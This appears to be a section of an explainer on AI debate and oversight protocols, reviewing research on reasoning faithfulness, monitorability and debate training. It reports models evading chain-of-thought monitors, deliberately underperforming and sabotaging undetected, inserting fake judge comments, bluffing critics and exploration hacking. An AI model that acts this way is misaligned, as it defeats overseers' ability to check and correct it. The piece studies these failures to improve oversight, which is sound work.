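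Models still reach conclusions that their stated steps don't support. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews cases in which models made errors in intermediate steps but gave the right final answer, which suggests that some of the computation never appeared in the text. For an overseer this is almost as bad as a wrong answer, because the subanswers the judge checked aren't why the main answer is right.

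*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested faithfulness another way, by measuring how often the answers of 16 models needed a given step. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, the figure was 54% on school mathematics problems. But when Grok-4 judged whether a text was positive or negative in its reasoning mode, only 1.4% of its steps were necessary, a smaller share than without that mode.

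Models may look worse on tasks like that last one than they would on the questions an overseer cares about. A model can classify a review as positive without writing out an argument. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that otherwise a model may keep writing long after it has reached one. Models are more likely to need their reasoning on hard main questions. But a model that needs its subanswers can also rely on something else, as the 2023 model did when it combined them with the user's suggestion.

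### How well can an overseer monitor the reasoning?

OpenAI aims for *monitorability*, a more modest goal than faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task, from the reasoning the monitor can see. If a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it.

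In a decomposition, the missing step would count as background knowledge that the model and the monitor share. The argument doesn't extend to steps that only the model knows. If the model leaves out "no other restriction applies to this bridge" because it has checked, the monitor can't tell whether the model checked or never considered other restrictions.

By this measure, the newest evidence is discouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

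OpenAI notes that most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI also saw no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning.

Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to explain the decline in Astra's monitorability. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so a model that wrote less might score worse for that reason alone. But according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

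These tests check for misbehaviour, not whether a main answer follows from its subanswers. But they are relevant to anyone who planned to read the subquestions and subanswers in a model's own reasoning instead of using separate contexts. That plan works only if the model writes down what it actually uses, and Astra has more control over what it writes down than its predecessor did. Whether a model learns to use that control against an overseer depends on its training, which the next section covers.

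### Errors that repeat

Asking one model a question three times gives much weaker evidence than asking three clerks who remember a lost record independently. Salla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, reasoning step by step, got 84% of the answers right. They also had it answer each question 20 times and took the most common answer. If each attempt had been right 84% of the time, independently of the others, the most common answer would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. It was right only 86% of the time, because DeepSeek-R1 mostly kept getting the same questions wrong. The single and repeated answers used different sampling settings, but that could hardly account for so large a gap.

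Using a different model may not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues averaged results over 16 models and found questions with low accuracy but stable answers, including a significant cluster in high-school statistics. They suggest that the models share misconceptions, possibly because of how developers train them. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The averages show that many models were consistently wrong on the same questions, but each model could have settled on a different wrong answer.

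Both results concern repeated attempts at one question, whereas a tree contains many different questions, and a single misconception can affect all those of a certain kind. Suppose a model wrongly treats the register as always showing the current rating. It will then answer that there has been no cut for each bridge where the register shows only the original figure, however many subquestions are added about later years or other inspection reports. Stability doesn't help here, because the chance of error on these questions is close to 100%.

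A human judge who looks at a few of the affected leaves may well notice the misconception, but a model judge that shares it will approve all of them.

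## What happens when models are trained under these protocols?

The models in the previous section gave inconsistent or unfaithful answers even though nobody had trained them to win a judge's approval. Debate does train models to win it, because after each debate *reinforcement learning* adjusts a model to do more of whatever the judge rewarded. The theorems about debate describe best play or an equilibrium, which training may not reach.

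Suppose the judge tends to believe any answer that cites an entry number in the bridge register. Alice can earn the reward by looking up the rating and any cuts to it, or by making up an entry number. If making one up earns the reward more often, training will make it more common. Bob could expose the fake number, but he learns to do so only if he tries it during training and the judge accepts his objection.

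A model is *reward hacking* when it earns the reward without doing the intended task. The post *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares this to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert. This is tolerable for small jobs, which the non-expert can mostly check, but as jobs get larger, the most persuasive work becomes less likely to be the best.

### What else has to go right

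In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained this way. Their example is a system that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game.
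2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The debate theorems mostly support the second claim. The first depends on what training finds.

A developer can see when rewards level off, which suggests that neither debater is still improving. But the debaters may only have reached a *local* equilibrium, in which small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. For example, both might have settled into arguing about original ratings. Bob would win more often by asking about cuts, but training can't reinforce that if he never does it. Buhl and colleagues note that people can compute equilibria quickly for games small enough to list in a table, but they count this as weak evidence because debate is far larger.

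Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model to see how much reward a wider search would find. They don't know how to get a robust guarantee from these ideas, and they call this a major gap.

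To keep the error rate low after training, the developers would keep holding debates about the system's answers while it is in use, and retrain it on the results. This works only if a few mistakes are tolerable. If the worst decision does one unit of damage and the developers retrain the system after every 1,000 decisions, it could do up to 1,000 units of damage before retraining corrects it. Even one mistake may be too many, for example if it puts a truck on a weak bridge. The research system would therefore work in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and send back something like a research paper, after which the developers would reset the data centre.

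The paper would go through several debates, and the developers would use it only if it passed them all. Repeating the debate helps less than it seems to if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind, though they expect better techniques to help.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice, the prover, defended an answer against Bob, the estimator. At the leaves, a much stronger commercial model decided what was true by taking the majority result of several checks.

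Alice and Bob both started as a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters. Bob was trained to minimise the *Brier score*, the squared difference between his probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Alice was rewarded for exposing subclaims that Bob had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with Bob trained in every round and Alice in every fifth.

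Neither improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model barely changed. In a sample debate from a larger version with 3 billion parameters, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, the next had no direct connection to the first, and Bob's probabilities stayed near 50%. A version with 8 billion parameters took four days to train for 120 rounds and did no better.

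The problem seems to start with the decomposition. If a subclaim is barely related to the main claim, a correct verdict on it reveals almost nothing about the main answer, so Alice's reward is mostly noise and gives her little to learn from. Guan and Hou describe how these failures reinforce one another, and conclude that the protocol's incentives don't automatically produce something ordinary training can learn.

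That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The paper's abstract also says that the models came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that has hardly changed can't have learned to exploit much. Guan and Hou describe two comparison systems, a single model and an ordinary debate, but report no results for either, so it is unclear whether this protocol was at fault or models so small would have failed at any similar task. They do list the small models and shallow trees among their limitations.

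The formal guarantee didn't apply to this experiment anyway, because it requires valid, stable decompositions and an estimator that responds well to Alice's strategy, and the experiment had neither. The rules were also simpler than in the theory. Bob gave each subclaim a separate probability and lost nothing when Alice gained. The experiment also didn't test for obfuscated arguments.

Guan and Hou suggest training in stages: first make the leaf verdicts reliable, then filter out incoherent decompositions, then train the estimator by itself, and finally let the two compete. This is sensible because each stage would show which assumption had failed, but nobody has reported trying it on this protocol.

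### Training a critic to convince a judge

Two larger experiments in 2026 used mathematics problems and a simpler game, in which Alice writes a solution, Bob argues that it is wrong, and a fixed judge decides whether to accept it. One model learns to play both Alice and Bob. The researchers have the correct answers but use them only to measure the results, because an overseer wouldn't have them. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), a progress report published in July, describes one experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe the other, from Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

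| | *RL on Debate Games* | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | The harder levels of MATH, a public set of competition problems | Private problems similar to a US mathematics competition |
| Debaters | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | A model of Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Alice's solutions | Improved throughout training | Improved, then stayed near their best |
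| The judge's verdicts | Became much less accurate | Stayed about as accurate for much longer than without Bob |

Both experiments compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge read her solution without hearing from a critic, as in consultancy. In the other, which the researchers expected to give the best result, an answer checker rewarded her for correct final answers.

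Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' Alice soon learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions, and was doing so in about 90% of them by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Adding Bob prevented most of this. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. A gain of two percentage points is small, but Alice also stayed near her peak. This matters more in practice because someone without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training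 at the right moment.

The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, the judge was too easily impressed by length, and Bob won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error at length, which is what an overseer would most want him to do.

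*RL on Debate Games* shows how such a critic can mislead a judge. In the four-turn version, Bob learned to use harsh, emotional language to declare every solution inadequate. He sometimes began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. After about 50 steps of training, the weaker judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, did so too, but more gradually.

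Alice's solutions still improved. With the weaker judge, they ended up better than those of the Alice who had no critic, though worse than those of the Alice who trained on correct answers. One likely reason is that the training compared eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions are still accepted four times as often, so training favours them. If the judge had rejected correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, Alice would have had nothing to learn from.

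This result comes from a single random seed. The researchers also say that they put more work into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for the version without a critic, and that they lacked some important controls. They call the findings "signs-of-life".

### Where the mathematics debates fall short of the theory

The main failure in both experiments was in how the judge responded to the critic. An additional test by Kenton and colleagues supports this. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when he was rewarded for doing so, but made slow progress when he was instead rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. His difficulty was therefore in persuading the judge, possibly because the judge's feedback was too noisy or because it rarely changed its verdict.

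The guarantees from earlier sections didn't apply here either, because no aggregation rule computed the main answer from subanswers and the debate didn't narrow to a leaf that the judge could reliably decide. The judge had to rule on the whole solution. Even if Bob showed that one step was wrong, the final answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines free-form debates, which also lack a rule connecting what the debaters establish to the final verdict.

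Laying out the steps wasn't enough to protect the judge. When Kenton and colleagues had Alice present her solution as short numbered steps, without a critic, her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that she put effort into the format that would otherwise have gone into the mathematics.

Debate training also has a different aim from using debate to check a particular answer. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first response when the model is in use, and that Bob is there to improve the training signal. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth, so he may lie if that leads to better answers from Alice.

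By that standard, both experiments had some success. But a person who asks whether *this* truck may cross *this* bridge gets Alice's answer with no debate to check it against. As with amplification, the decomposition shapes the model during training but isn't used afterward. Running the debate again when the answer matters would help only if Bob's objections were worth reading, and a critic trained to win by any means is poorly suited to producing such objections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that both debaters must be trying to win. If the models already shared harmful aims, they could cooperate to fool the judge.

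### What seems to help

Giving Alice an extra turn to reply helped when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied on bluffs, such as invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often accepted them. Alice's reply made the judge more reliable, and Alice's accuracy came close to what it had been with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies were not exemplary arguments, since she had also learned to use capital letters and accuse Bob.

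*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) provides further evidence that longer debates help. It imitated training by sampling many responses and selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, extra rounds reduced the damage when this selection had begun to exploit the judge. But selecting for better critiques as well made no measurable difference, so an unchanging critic was about as good as one that adapted.

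In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, by contrast, a fixed critic did about the same as no critic, or worse. The tasks and models were different, but the method may also matter. Sampling can find only behaviour that the original model already produces occasionally, while reinforcement learning can gradually build up behaviour that was almost absent. A fixed critic might therefore cope with sampling but fail under reinforcement learning. This matters because debate is supposed to work by giving the critic a reason to keep up with whatever Alice learns.

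Other remedies are still proposals. *RL on Debate Games* suggests penalising Bob when Alice can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements simultaneously so that neither gets the last word. It leaves open whether such changes will make the protocol robust or whether each will just expose a subtler problem. Before training, it also makes sense to check that the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, which found that debate between untrained models helps only when this is true.

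Training can overcome some bad behaviour. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, sometimes remarking that she was supposed to be wrong. Reinforcement learning soon taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. They call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than an aim that a model acquired in earlier training and learned to hide.

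### When every judge makes the same mistake

Better training doesn't help if the judges are wrong. Suppose the register lists the original rating in one column and later reductions in another, and every judge takes the first column to be the current limit. Bob correctly says that the limit is now 34 tonnes, and the judge rules against him. Over many debates, Alice learns to say 44 and Bob learns that objecting is useless. Both are now playing well, but their debates still lead to the truck crossing a bridge that can't carry it.

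Buhl and colleagues define the ideal that debate approximates as asking a human judge, or a simulation of one, about every leaf of every possible breakdown of the question. Irving's point about systematic bias applies to this ideal too, so even a perfect debate can reproduce the judges' mistake.

The safety case therefore requires human judgments, or simulations of them, to be reliable enough on the questions that judges face. High average accuracy may not show this, because the debaters help determine which questions come up. Suppose judges are right about 99% of all leaves, and their mistakes all concern that one column in the register. Before training, only 1% of leaves may involve it. But Alice writes the subquestions, and training rewards her for steering disputes toward leaves where judges will believe something false. After training, half the leaves might involve that column, and judges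 would be wrong about half the leaves they saw.

For the same reason, exploration can help or hurt. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters have tried every high-reward strategy, but they note that more exploration doesn't necessarily help when the reward itself is bad. The debaters may get better at finding what people misjudge.

One response is to choose the subject carefully. Buhl and colleagues restrict their example to questions about AI research, where they expect less systematic bias, and exclude value judgments. This lowers the risk, but it also excludes some of the questions people most want help with. Another response is to replace the human with a model. *RL on Debate Games* considers fine-tuning the judge to agree with people on a necessarily small set of debates. Such a judge would be faster and more consistent, but if all the people in the sample misread the register,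 it would learn to misread it too.

Debate itself may correct some mistaken beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes account of judges' prior beliefs, so that those who already knew the answer don't make debate look effective. Its main result, given in the title, is a warning for anyone planning to use a weaker model in place of a person. Judges who began with low confidence benefited more from debate. This is encouraging for questions on which people are unsure, but debate may help less with shared misconceptions, because people often feel sure of them.

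Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also see debate as a promising way to make oversight less vulnerable to bias on contested subjects. But judges' initial accuracy may not predict their accuracy after debaters have trained against them. In *RL on Debate Games*, the stronger judge was almost always right at the start but came to reject more of the correct solutions as training went on.

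### When every answer is correct but the choice isn't neutral

Even if the judge is reliable and every subanswer is correct, Alice may still have some freedom to choose which facts to mention. In world 4 of the bridge example, the original rating was 30 tonnes and the authority has since cut it. Either fact is enough reason to refuse the truck. Alice can mention the low original rating, which suggests that the builders designed a weak bridge, or the cut, which suggests that the bridge has deteriorated. The judge makes the right decision in both cases but gets a different impression of the bridge.

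One such choice hardly matters, but if a model supports thousands of decisions and always selects the facts that make the builders look careless, its users may come to distrust the builders, even though every answer was right. Sufficiency doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't determine which of several sufficient sets the model uses. If all the choices win equally often, the reward doesn't penalize the preference.

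Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. They distinguish the *task objective*, such as winning the debate, from a *latent objective*, some other effect that a debater might pursue through what it says. The danger is a debater that rules out every strategy that wins too rarely, then picks whichever remaining one best serves the latent objective. It can do this without breaking a rule or causing a wrong verdict.

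As an example, they measure how much a debate's transcript can reveal about something unrelated to the question. They use a version of the doubly efficient protocol. It has to allow small inaccuracies in the probabilities that Alice states, since nobody can estimate a probability exactly, but this also allows small deliberate biases. Holland and colleagues show that such biases can leave the debate's outcome unchanged while the information they reveal adds up over the rounds.

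Their remedy lets Bob look for a pattern across several rounds instead of checking each statement separately. Honest errors should go in both directions, so a series of small errors in the same direction is suspicious even if each is acceptable by itself. This check leaves less room for persistent bias but gives the judge more work. It also addresses only the kind of bias in their model. A debater that chooses among true facts about a bridge makes no error for Bob to measure.

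The analysis shows what a debater could do under these rules, but it isn't evidence that trained models do it. An overseer could reduce the model's freedom to choose subquestions by having someone else write them, or by collecting several sufficient sets and picking one at random. Both options make the model less useful, because finding even one good decomposition is often the hardest part of the job.
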